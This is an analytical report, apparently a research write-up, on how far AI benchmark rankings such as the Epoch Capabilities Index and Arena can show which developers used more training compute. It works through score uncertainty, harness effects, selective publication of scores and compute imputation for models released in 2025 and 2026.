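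Until recently, too much compute got past the export controls for them to provide a good test. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, and according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, the Institute for Progress expects this remote access to grow from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Chinese developers therefore had a good deal more compute than the controls alone would imply, though still much less than their American rivals.

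China's domestic chips can't fill the gap soon. In November 2026, Epoch published a study of a Huawei data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that Epoch started from satellite images, measured the cooling equipment on the buildings, and estimated the site's electrical power from how much heat that equipment could remove. Epoch then used Huawei's chip sales to infer that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. The capacity of the substation and the backup generators gave power figures in the same range.

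| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing equipment | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Capital cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |

The figures in the first three rows come from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and its page on Colossus 2. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's power and cost but only 7% of its computing capacity, so each unit of compute takes about two and a half times as much electricity and money. This reduces the advantage of China's abundant power. Chinese chips also have buggier, worse-documented software, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips when they can get them. Huawei lacks the fast memory it would need to make more chips. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times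 as much usable memory as China produces in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Horinger is one site owned by a chipmaker, so its size is a poor guide to how much compute DeepSeek or Moonshot can use. A small site also doesn't rule out a strong model. On paper, Horinger could perform the operations in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's final training run in three to five days. A chip shortage does more to limit the experiments before such a run, reinforcement learning and serving users.

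The controls became a sharper test in the autumn of 2026, when the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on data centers elsewhere in Asia that rent chips to Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. It also suggests that the gap, which Mozilla had put at three to six months in September, could grow to nine months.

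If it does, compute will not be the only possible cause, because Anthropic tightened its defenses against distillation in the same months. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with those defenses while trying to move to Huawei's chips. Researchers could separate the effects of the two measures only if the measures affected different developers or came at different times.

Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, attributes Chinese startups' lack of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Even without export controls, these firms would have had trouble paying for as much compute as OpenAI has.

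### Staff and data

Staffing figures for Chinese developers are evidence against headcount as a major cause. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, reports that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and that Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do. DeepSeek's best model was then 3 points behind Anthropic's. Staff quality might matter more than headcount, but the evidence on quality is mixed. More than half of the top researchers at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, are of Chinese origin, but of 100 such researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. None of these figures measures the effect of researchers on benchmark scores at equal compute.

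Claims about data are harder to test because developers publish little about what they train on. Qian argues that Chinese and American developers pre-train on largely the same text, since Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers. Owning a lot of raw data doesn't seem to be enough to rank highly, as Meta had two decades of posts and photos when it released Llama 4.

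Specialized data for post-training could matter more. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. Qian describes China's industry for such data as much less developed than America's, with Chinese developers still buying specialized datasets. That could explain part of their lag, but developers with few chips would also have less compute for post-training, and no public comparison separates the effects of data and compute.

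## How certain is the order at the top of a ranking?

The comparisons of rank and compute so far have treated ECI scores as exact, but the order at the top of the index is often not much more certain than a coin toss. Since o1, a new leader has typically beaten the old one by about 2 points, while the 90% interval around a leader's score has typically been about 5 points wide. The intervals also leave out influences that can move a score by more than 2 points, such as the choice of tests and the software that runs them. Rankings based on human votes have similar problems, as well as others.

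### From test scores to one number

The ECI uses the S-curve from the Rosetta Stone paper on its own scale. Written out, with C for the model's capability and D and α for the benchmark's difficulty and slope, it is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (C - D)}}$$

Epoch AI puts the difficulty of ARC-AGI at 145.4 and its slope at 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 155, α(C − D) is 0.21 × 9.6 = 2.02, so the expected score is 1/(1 + e^−2.02), or 88%. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 68% there. Raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

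A benchmark gets a high difficulty value if models that do well elsewhere do badly on it. The index is fitted only to benchmark scores, not to release dates, developers or compute, so it has no built-in relationship with compute.

Real scores scatter around the expected ones. Each benchmark has its own noise level σ_b, the standard deviation of scores when the expected score μ is 50%. The scatter shrinks toward 0% and 100%:

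$$\text{standard deviation} = 2\sigma_b\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

Dividing this by the rate at which the expected score rises with capability gives the approximate error in C when one knows only a single score:

$$\text{error in } C \approx \frac{2\sigma_b}{\alpha\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}}$$

The table applies this to the two benchmarks, using a σ_b of 0.1 for both. Epoch centers its starting assumption for a typical benchmark on that value, but the true values for these two may differ.

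| Model's ECI | Expected on ARC-AGI | Error in ECI points | Expected on WeirdML | Error in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | 48% | 1.9 | 49% | 5.0 |
| 155 | 88% | 3.0 | 68% | 5.4 |
| 165 | 98% | 7.6 | 83% | 6.6 |
| 175 | 99.8% | 21 | 91% | 8.9 |

ARC-AGI is the better test for a model near its difficulty but nearly useless for one thirty points above it. Epoch therefore ranks a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9, though it counts all the scores of a model that qualifies. The 98% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level math problems, would not count toward the four.

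The strongest models are the hardest to measure because most existing benchmarks are too easy for them. Suppose each benchmark measures a model's capability with a standard error of 7 points, and the errors are independent. If two models differ by 2 points, it would take about 66 benchmarks to identify the better one with 95% confidence. The ECI draws on more than 50, but no model has results on all of them. If harder benchmarks reduced the standard error to 3 points, about 12 would be enough.

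### What a 90% interval covers

Until November 2026, Epoch got its intervals from a bootstrap, which refits the index many times on randomly resampled data. The Bayesian method that replaced it starts with a broad range of possible values for each unknown and uses the observed scores to identify plausible combinations. It then draws thousands of these combinations at random, each a complete set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that could have produced the scores. A model's ECI is its average capability over all the draws, and its 90% credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

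Epoch AI rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 keep fixed scores. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Intervals get wider with distance from GPT-5. The September 2026 data came from the bootstrap but already used the two fixed points. In that data, the interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 (149.6), 3.7 for GPT-5.4 (156.5) and 6.4 for Claude Fable 5 (162.5).

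Some of that extra width is shared among the newest models. If the true distance between GPT-5 and the newest models is larger than estimated, all the newest models move up together and their order stays the same. Overlapping intervals can therefore make an order look less certain than it is. The Bayesian draws avoid this problem because one can count the share of draws in which one model is above another. Epoch AI's two reasons for the change are direct comparison between models and better-justified uncertainty estimates.

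An interval can also be very wide when a model has few informative results. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, scored 143.8 in that month's data, with an interval from 140.5 to 157.8. GPT-5 led with 150, so the data didn't rule out that Qwen3-Max was the strongest model, though this was very unlikely.

### Two points against five

Epoch AI reports that the frontier rises by 14 points a year. At that rate, it rises by 1.9 points in seven weeks, the median length of a lead. The median gain of the eleven new leaders after o1 was similar, at 2.0 points in the September data. Ten of these leaders (all but GPT-5) have an interval, and for seven of the ten, the previous record lay inside it.

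If two models are 2 points apart and each has an interval 5 points wide, there is about an 80% chance that the higher-ranked one is really stronger, assuming independent and normally distributed errors. Shared errors would raise this probability somewhat. So most new leaders probably were better than the models they replaced, but a list of a dozen leaders is likely to contain a couple that were not.

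Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are the clearest case of an order that the data could not settle. They switched places twice within three months, although neither model had changed. The table includes Epoch AI's intervals for July and September. ProPakistani reported the June scores without intervals.

| Edition of the index | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Fable 5's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 161 | 160 | 1 |
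| July 2026 | 161.00 (158.16–169.22) | 161.29 (158.43–170.30) | −0.29 |
| September 2026 | 162.48 (159.33–165.76) | 161.71 (158.95–164.88) | 0.77 |

In July, 0.29 points separated two models whose intervals were each more than 11 points wide. Even with its September lead, Fable 5 has only about a 60% chance of being the stronger of the two, again assuming independent errors.

The intervals roughly halved between July and September. Much of that change probably comes from measuring every model's position relative to GPT-5, which removes the uncertainty that all models share, rather than from better data. In July, GPT-5 had an interval from 147.3 to 156.3, although its score was 150 by definition. By September it had no interval.

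By September, Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 5 (161.6) and GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) were within a point and a half of each other, and each one's score lay inside the intervals of the other three. On the same independence assumption, Fable 5 was the most likely of the four to be the strongest, but its probability was only about 42%.

The highest of several close estimates also tends to be too high. If four models were equally capable and each estimate had an independent error of about 1.8 points, the top score would on average be 1.9 points above the true value, as much as the typical gain of a new leader. A record score may therefore fall as more results come in, even if no later model has beaten it.

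Most scores moved by less than half a point between the July and September editions, but a few recent models moved more. Fable 5 gained 1.5 points and Meta's Muse Spark lost 2.0. In the September data, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.20, released in February 2026, scores 152.1, three points above Grok 4.3 Beta, which came out two months later. The best models Meta and SpaceXAI had as of June 2026 are half a point apart in the September data, compared with almost six points in the July data used for the earlier comparison of developers. Meta still ranks fourth and SpaceXAI fifth, but SpaceXAI's progress after Grok 4 looks much better in the September data.

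Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 in November is harder to interpret. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to leaders up to June, predicts about 168 for a new leader at that time, and 174 is the top of the 90% prediction interval. The record could therefore reflect either a real jump in capability or an effect of the new method. GPT-6 Astra's 166 in September was almost exactly on the trend.

### The choice of tests

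An interval accounts for noise in the scores on the benchmarks Epoch chose, but not for the fact that a different set of benchmarks could rank the models differently.

Benchmarks appear to rank models in broadly similar orders. Epoch AI compared each benchmark's ranking with the ECI's and found a median rank correlation of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Math tests correlated with coding tests nearly as strongly as with other math tests, which is Epoch's main justification for using a single index.

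These correlations overstate how well the tests agree about the leaders. Each benchmark is also an input to the ECI, so some of the agreement is automatic. The models also differ widely in age. METR's time horizon results run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any sensible test would rank those two correctly. Epoch warns that benchmarks covering a long period tend to correlate more highly.

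A benchmark can have a high rank correlation with the true order of models and still be wrong about which model is best. Suppose two developers each release one model in each of ten generations, and every generation is better than the last. A benchmark that orders the generations correctly but reverses the two models within each one would still have a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true order.

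The type of test does affect the order of rival models from the same generation. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but trailed it on software engineering. A weighted average of the two scores would put the models level if software engineering got 40% of the weight. Someone who cared mostly about coding could reasonably have called Fable 5.1 the leader.

Astra's score for math alone was 170, meaning it did as well on the math tests as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Epoch AI found in May that, across most generations, Claude models have done better on software engineering and worse on math than their general scores would suggest. The math gap may be closing, as it was under a point for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. But as long as the pattern holds, adding math tests to the index will tend to lower the scores of Anthropic's models a little, and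 adding coding tests will tend to raise them.

An alternative to the single score is to estimate several skills for each model, such as abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. That would fit profiles like Astra's and Fable's better, but a model that only just meets Epoch's minimum has four informative scores from which to estimate four skills. When researchers have fitted four skills to this kind of data, repeated runs have produced different solutions until the researchers added assumptions, for example that each release in a family probably improves on the one before. That assumption is reasonable for describing progress, but it partly determines in advance where the newest model ranks. Each of the four skills may also have a different leader.

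Developers have some influence over which scores exist, because they can publish favorable results and leave out the rest. To limit this, Epoch AI runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report results whether they are good or bad. That works less well in the first days after a release, when news outlets announce a new leader and most of the available scores may come from the developer.

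### Effort, harnesses and wrong answers

The ECI combines a model's effort settings into one score by using its best result on each benchmark. This is a sensible way to measure what a model can do, but a model tested at five settings has more chances of a lucky result than one tested at a single setting.

Separate scores for each setting can look quite different. An early edition of Epoch AI's index gave GPT-5 mini 142.0 for its medium setting, while the July 2026 edition gives it 145.8 for all settings. Some of that 3.8-point difference comes from other changes to the index, so it doesn't isolate the effect of effort, but it is almost twice the typical gain of a new leader.

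The harness can matter even more. This is the program that presents the test to the model, records what the model has done and passes its actions back. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra got that score with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. With the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all developers, Astra got 62.7%.

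Both scores are correct. The 99.9% is relevant to customers who buy Astra from OpenAI, because they can use those features. For ranking developers, 62.7% is fairer because the rivals' models ran under the same conditions. On a benchmark as steep as the original ARC-AGI, the ECI formula would treat the gap between the two scores as equivalent to about 30 points. A ranking that took one company's score from its own harness and another's from the standard one could therefore get the order badly wrong.

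Faulty questions do the most harm at the top of a ranking, because a wrong answer key penalizes models strong enough to find the right answer but not weaker models that would have failed the question anyway. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a correction that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Scores from before and after the correction aren't comparable, and mixing them would favor models tested on the corrected version.

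The corrected Tier 4 set has only 43 problems, so each is worth 2.3 percentage points. OpenAI's 98% corresponds to 42 correct answers. A single remaining error in the set would be enough to explain the one miss, and a second model with 41 correct answers could easily be behind by chance.

### Rankings by human vote

Arena, the site formerly called LMArena, avoids answer keys altogether. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. From the votes, the site computes a rating R for each model, such that the chance of model A beating model B is

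$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Only differences between ratings matter. A model with a 10-point lead over a rival wins 51.4% of their contests. Confidently distinguishing that rate from 50% would take about 4,600 votes between those two models alone, though votes against other models also help.

Chatbot Arena's policies caused more concern than its statistics. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions from Meta in the months before the company released Llama 4.

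Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. If the ratings of 27 equal versions varied around their true value with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest would on average be 20 points too high. To measure the effect of chance alone, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which got ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. Votes cast after release should reduce this kind of inflation, but they don't remove the advantage of having had 27 tries at learning what voters like.

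The researchers also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the voting data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. A developer that sees more real requests has more to train its models on. The site disputed parts of the analysis and argued that any developer could submit more models. That is a fair reply about access, but selective publication still affects the ranking.

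A model's rating from votes can be far from its score on tests, as with Llama 4 Maverick. In April 2025, an experimental version that Meta had tuned for conversation took second place on the site. The version that Meta released came 32nd when the site added it. On the day of its release, Maverick was 12 points behind the leader on the ECI.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes that most affect the order of a ranking. Removing two of about 57,000 Chatbot Arena votes put a different model first. Both models were versions of GPT-4 Turbo, so a very close result was to be expected. The researchers also chose the two most influential votes, and removing two at random would almost never change the leader. Still, two careless votes could have decided which model came first. On MT-Bench, a smaller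 comparison with expert judges and carefully written questions, changing the leader required removing 83 of 2,575 votes, about 3%.

Votes also measure something different from test scores. Visitors often can't check whether a long technical answer is right, and they tend to like longer, better formatted answers. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public may want to know what visitors prefer, but votes are weaker evidence of how well a model does on hard problems.

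### The same models on different rankings

The ECI and the Artificial Analysis index mostly agree about which two or three models are at the top and disagree about their order.

| Period in 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| July to September | Fable 5 (162.5), Opus 5 (161.6), GPT-5.6 Sol (161.1) | Opus 5 (61), Fable 5 (60), GPT-5.6 Sol (59) |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (166), Fable 5.1 (164) | GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 tied (53) |
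| November | Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the top two places | Fable 5.2 (65), GPT-6.2 Astra second |

The first row includes only models that appear on both lists, so GPT-5.5 Pro is missing. The two indexes agree most in the November row. Epoch AI named Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on the ECI on November 17, and Artificial Analysis had the same top two. Because the indexes use different tests, weights and effort settings, their agreement is better evidence than a narrow interval on either one. They aren't fully independent, though, because both rely on public benchmarks that developers know and prepare for.

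Scores on the Artificial Analysis index also change when the company changes its tests. Fable 5.1 scored 66 on one version in September and 53 on the version in use by September 9. Because the index uses whole numbers, Fable 5.1 and Astra could be almost a point apart despite their tie.

Arena's rankings differ more from the other two. When Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached the top of Arena's coding leaderboard in July 2026, seven earlier models had higher ECI scores in Epoch's September data, the highest by about 5 points. This is partly because a coding leaderboard and a general index measure different things. Kimi K3 may also have been better at the kind of coding that visitors ask for and can judge by eye. Epoch excludes ratings like Arena's from the ECI because its formula requires scores between 0 and 1.

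## When can a ranking tell us about compute?

Within one family of models, a higher score usually means more training compute, and the gap between two scores gives the compute ratio to within a factor of a few. This inference mostly fails between developers, because a model's score leaves its training compute uncertain by a factor of about 25 in either direction. A typical two-point lead is barely evidence of which developer did the larger training run. People still make the inference, and Epoch AI has had to for some models about which little else is public.

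### Reading compute off a curve

Epoch AI estimated the training compute of leading language models of 2024 by finding their benchmark scores on S-shaped curves of score against compute, fitted to models whose compute is known.

In an invented example, one benchmark's fitted curve of score against compute passes 50% at 1e25 FLOP, and the odds of a right answer rise 3.3-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. A closed model that scores 60% would have taken about 2.2e25 FLOP. On another benchmark, the curve passes 50% at 3.2e25 FLOP and the odds rise only 2.2-fold, so the same model's score of 40% gives an estimate of 9.8e24 FLOP. The geometric mean of the two estimates is 1.5e25 FLOP. Estimates get worse near the top of a curve because small differences in score change them more. On the first benchmark, two more percentage points raise the estimate by about 17% if the model scores 60%,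 but double it if the model scores 93%.

Epoch checks that its estimates stay reasonable when it holds out some of the scores, and it also uses what it knows about the developer's computing resources. For the 2024 models, it fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Less efficient models need more compute to reach the same score, so including them would have raised the estimates. This restriction helps only to the extent that the closed developer's models are similar in efficiency to those in the fit. If the developer's methods were twice as efficient, the estimate would be double the true figure, and the error could not be detected from the scores.

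Compute figures imputed from benchmark scores can't be used to test whether compute predicts scores, because the imputation already relies on that relationship. For example, the twelve 2025 models with compute figures had a rank correlation of 0.19 between compute and ECI score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 came out the same year but have no compute figures. Starting from GPT-5's 6.6e25 FLOP and assuming 9.2 ECI points per tenfold increase in compute gives imputed values of 2.5e25, 1.6e26 and 6.0e25 FLOP, respectively. Adding these three models raises the correlation to 0.29 without any new information about Google's or Anthropic's compute. If every model's compute were imputed this way, the correlation would be exactly 1.

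Epoch AI advises leaving out imputed figures, but the models that need them tend to be strong closed ones, so a comparison without those models gives little information about the top of a ranking.

### Converting ECI points into compute

Ho and colleagues used the formula C = k ln F + b, which can be inverted to give a model's training compute F from its capability C and efficiency term b. The two models that fix the ECI scale are 20 ECI points apart and 0.84 apart in the paper's units, so one of those units equals 23.8 ECI points. The average k of 0.168 therefore corresponds to 4.0 ECI points for each 2.72-fold increase in compute, or 9.2 for each tenfold increase. The conversion puts o3 at 146.7, GPT-4.5 at 136.7 and GPT-4 at 125.0, all within about a point of their scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data.

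For two models with ECI scores E₁ and E₂, the ratio of their training compute is then

$$\frac{F_1}{F_2} = \exp\left(\frac{(E_1 - E_2) - (B_1 - B_2)}{4.0}\right)$$

where B is b in ECI points. If the two models are equally efficient, the B terms cancel and a two-point gap means 1.6 times as much compute.

The formula also converts a 90% interval for a score into a range of compute. In Epoch AI's July data, Claude Fable 5's interval ran from 158.2 to 169.2, a width of 11.06 before rounding. With k = 4.0, exp(11.06/4.0) is about 16, so even if we knew the model's efficiency exactly, its highest plausible compute would be about 16 times its lowest. The table repeats the calculation for three models, two editions of the index, and the lowest, average and highest k in the Rosetta Stone paper. These are this report's own calculations, not published estimates.

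| Model and edition | Width of interval (ECI points) | Range of compute, k = 0.12 | k = 0.168 | k = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro, July 2026 | 11.9 | 64× | 19× | 12× |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 11.1 | 48× | 16× | 10× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, July 2026 | 9.1 | 25× | 10× | 7× |
| GPT-5.5 Pro, September 2026 | 5.9 | 8× | 4× | 3× |
| Claude Fable 5, September 2026 | 6.4 | 9× | 5× | 4× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, September 2026 | 2.9 | 3× | 2× | 2× |

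The July intervals give ranges of ten- to twentyfold at the average k, and the September intervals give two- to fivefold. The September figures are better for comparing models because they leave out uncertainty that all the models share.

The slope is less certain than three columns suggest. All three families behind it are Llama models, the best of which scores 129, so using it at 160 assumes that a tenfold increase in compute still adds as many points there as it did at 129 and below. The slope also depends on the edition of the index. Meta trained every size of Llama 2 on the same number of tokens, so the 70-billion-parameter model took ten times the compute of the 7-billion one. Epoch AI's September data put them 15 points apart, whereas the paper's k for that family implies 11. The smallest Llama 2 model's interval is 16 points wide, so the two numbers don't really conflict, but they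 don't determine the slope precisely.

### How far apart developers are

Errors in the score and the slope are small compared with differences in efficiency. A simple test is to estimate one model's compute from another's, assuming both are equally efficient, and compare the estimate with the recorded figure.

| Model to estimate | Reference model | Estimate from the scores (FLOP) | Recorded (FLOP) | Error |
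|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | 1.6e25 | 7.9e24 | 2× too high |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.4e24 | 9.7e24 | 1.2× too low |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5 | 5.5e25 | 9.7e24 | 6× too high |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Grok 4 | 4.5e26 | 4.2e24 | 107× too high |
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | 3.0e24 | 3.8e26 | 127× too low |

The estimates work when the two models come from the same developer and have similar training recipes. Recipes can differ even within one developer. For example, OpenAI gave GPT-5 reasoning training that GPT-4.5 lacked.

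The starkest pair is Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which score within half an ECI point of each other in both editions even though Grok 4's recorded compute is 120 times larger. At 4.0 points per 2.72-fold increase in compute, Grok 4 should have been 19 points ahead. Errors in the compute estimates could explain some of this discrepancy. Epoch labels Grok 4's compute "Speculative" and DeepSeek's "Likely", and if the two errors are independent, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 7,500. Grok 4 still probably used more compute, but this can't be inferred from the scores.

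The twelve models of 2025 give a rough measure of the usual scatter. Once the expected contribution of compute and 7 points a year for better methods are subtracted, their scores have a standard deviation of about 8 ECI points, equivalent to a sevenfold difference in compute. A 90% range is about 13 points either way, or a factor of 25 in compute. This scatter includes errors in the recorded compute, so the true differences in efficiency may be smaller. But the list leaves out weak models that took little compute, and including them would add scatter.

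Applied to Claude Fable 5, the method gives a central estimate of about 5e26 FLOP, similar to Grok 4's. Including the scatter and the score's interval widens this to a range of 2e25 to 1.4e28 FLOP. Anthropic's entire December 2025 fleet, running at 50% of peak speed, would have needed nine months to reach the upper figure, so that figure is far too high. A fleet estimate can narrow the range in a way that a better benchmark score can't, so Epoch has good reason to use other evidence when it imputes compute.

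### The developer correlation under small changes

The match between compute fleets and scores looked much stronger among the five American developers, with a rank correlation of 0.9 in June 2026. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.9, but 14 give at least 0.7 and 21 give at least 0.6.

When GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 swapped places between the July and September editions, the coefficient fell from 0.9 to 0.7, and the probability of getting one at least that high by chance rose from 4% to 12%. Epoch AI's September data cover releases up to mid-August, including SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 at 156.2 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 at 155.2, which puts SpaceXAI ahead of Meta. Epoch AI's fleet estimates leave it unclear whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute, so the table gives both cases.

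| Scores | Order of developers by best ECI | Correlation if OpenAI had the largest fleet | If Google DeepMind did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July edition, models to June 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| September edition, same period | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| September edition, models to mid-August | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI, Meta | 0.6 | 0.5 |

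All six values are positive, which is some evidence of a real relationship. But they aren't six independent tests, because they cover mostly the same models and all use the same fleet estimates for December 2025.

Adding the four Chinese developers weakens the result further. By mid-August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 (157.3) was ahead of the best models from Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max (156.4) was ahead of SpaceXAI's and Meta's. If all four Chinese fleets are smaller than SpaceXAI's, as Epoch's choice of developers implies, the coefficient for all nine developers is between 0.33 and 0.67, down from between 0.65 and 0.82 in June.

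### What a sound inference needs

A ranking can indicate which of two models took more compute if the gap between them is wider than the uncertainty. If the models are equally efficient and each has an interval 5 points wide, the leader needs to be about 3.5 points ahead for 95% confidence that it took more compute. If their efficiency is unknown, each with the 8-point scatter above, it needs to be about 18 points ahead. Both figures assume that every ratio of compute was equally likely beforehand. Eighteen points is more than a year of progress at the frontier, and close rivals are rarely that far apart. Ho and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI among others, were within about 0.2 units of each other. That is about 5 ECI points, or a 3.3-fold difference in compute if all ten were equally efficient.

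A ranking tells us more about compute when its order lasts, partly because one release is a poor guide to the next. In the September data, DeepSeek's August update of V4-Pro scored 155.2, six points above the April version. If compute alone explained that gain, it would have grown fourfold in under four months, but the name suggests that DeepSeek kept the model and improved its later training. SpaceXAI gained seven points between Grok 4.3 Beta in April and Grok 4.6 in August.

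Rankings differ between indexes and can change when an index is revised. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Opus 5 first, Fable 5 second and GPT-5.6 Sol third. Epoch's order was the reverse, with Sol first, Fable 5 at 161 and Opus 5 at 159, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. By September, Epoch's own data had Fable 5 first and Sol third. That month, Artificial Analysis went through three versions of its index in about a week, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra disappeared across these versions, although neither the models nor their training compute had changed. Fable 5.1 led by 66 to 61 on the first version and by 57 to 55 on the second, which dropped the saturated GPQA Diamond. The two tied at 53 on the third, which added Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench.

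Agreement between indexes is more persuasive. Fable 5.2 led both in November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that it passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index, and that Astra and Opus 5.5 had been sharing first place on the ECI. This agreement supports a conclusion about capability, but a conclusion about compute also requires knowing how efficient the developers are.

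We can estimate a model's compute from its ranking more reliably when we know how efficiently its developer uses compute. The best evidence of that is an earlier model from the same developer with published compute and a similar recipe, as DeepSeek-V3.2 was for V4-Pro. Open-weight developers often provide such a model. The leading closed developers don't, so outsiders have to assume a rival's efficiency. When DeepSeek-V3.2's compute was estimated this way, with Grok 4 as the reference, the result was off by a factor of 107.

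**Equal run-time compute.** The ECI uses each model's best result across its effort settings. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks, and developers and testers may have spent very different amounts per answer on them. On the last of the three September versions, the tied models, Astra and Fable 5.1, cost an average of $3.26 and $7.63 per task, respectively. They would probably not tie on equal budgets, but nobody has published that comparison.

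Adjusting for run-time compute is hard because more of it doesn't always help. On a programming benchmark run by Vals.ai, Opus 5 scored 76.7% at its lowest setting, 89.8% at "high", and about 88% at the two settings above that, which cost much more. The scores at all five settings come from one training run, so the choice of setting alone can change that run's score by about 13 percentage points.

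### "The leader has the largest run"

This claim usually meets none of the conditions. Since o1, new leaders have typically beaten the previous leader by 2 points. If efficiency is unknown and scores have a scatter of 8 points per model, a 2-point lead implies about a 57% probability that the leader used more training compute. The biggest jump, o1-mini's 6.6 points, would imply 73%, even though o1-mini was OpenAI's small model. In 2025, the only year with recorded compute for several large runs, GPT-5 led with less compute than Grok 4, GPT-4.5 or Grok 3.

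A test of factual knowledge may be a better clue to compute than an overall rank. Zhang and colleagues found that scores on knowledge-heavy tests depend more on scale than scores on hard math do. Among open-weight models, Artificial Analysis has also found a strong link between model size and accuracy on its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience. Fable 5 scored 40 on that test, seven more than the previous leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Decoder article *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* takes this as a hint that the model may be larger than any earlier public Anthropic model.

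That claim is narrower and easier to defend than "Fable 5 has the largest run". Training compute depends on the number of tokens and the amount of reinforcement learning as well as on model size. The link also comes from open-weight models, and Anthropic's training data may differ from theirs in ways that affect factual recall. Still, the claim compares Anthropic's models with each other, which removes some of the difference in efficiency.

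### "A developer far behind lacks compute"

Llama 4 Maverick scored 17 points below GPT-5. If the two models had been trained equally efficiently, that gap would mean Maverick used 70 times less training compute. The recorded figures differ 30-fold, so the score was a decent guide to the size of Meta's training run. But it gave little idea of the size of the lab's chip fleet, which was more than half as large as OpenAI's four months after GPT-5 came out. A low score can reflect a small run that the developer chose to do, a large run with poor methods, or a large fleet used mostly for other work.

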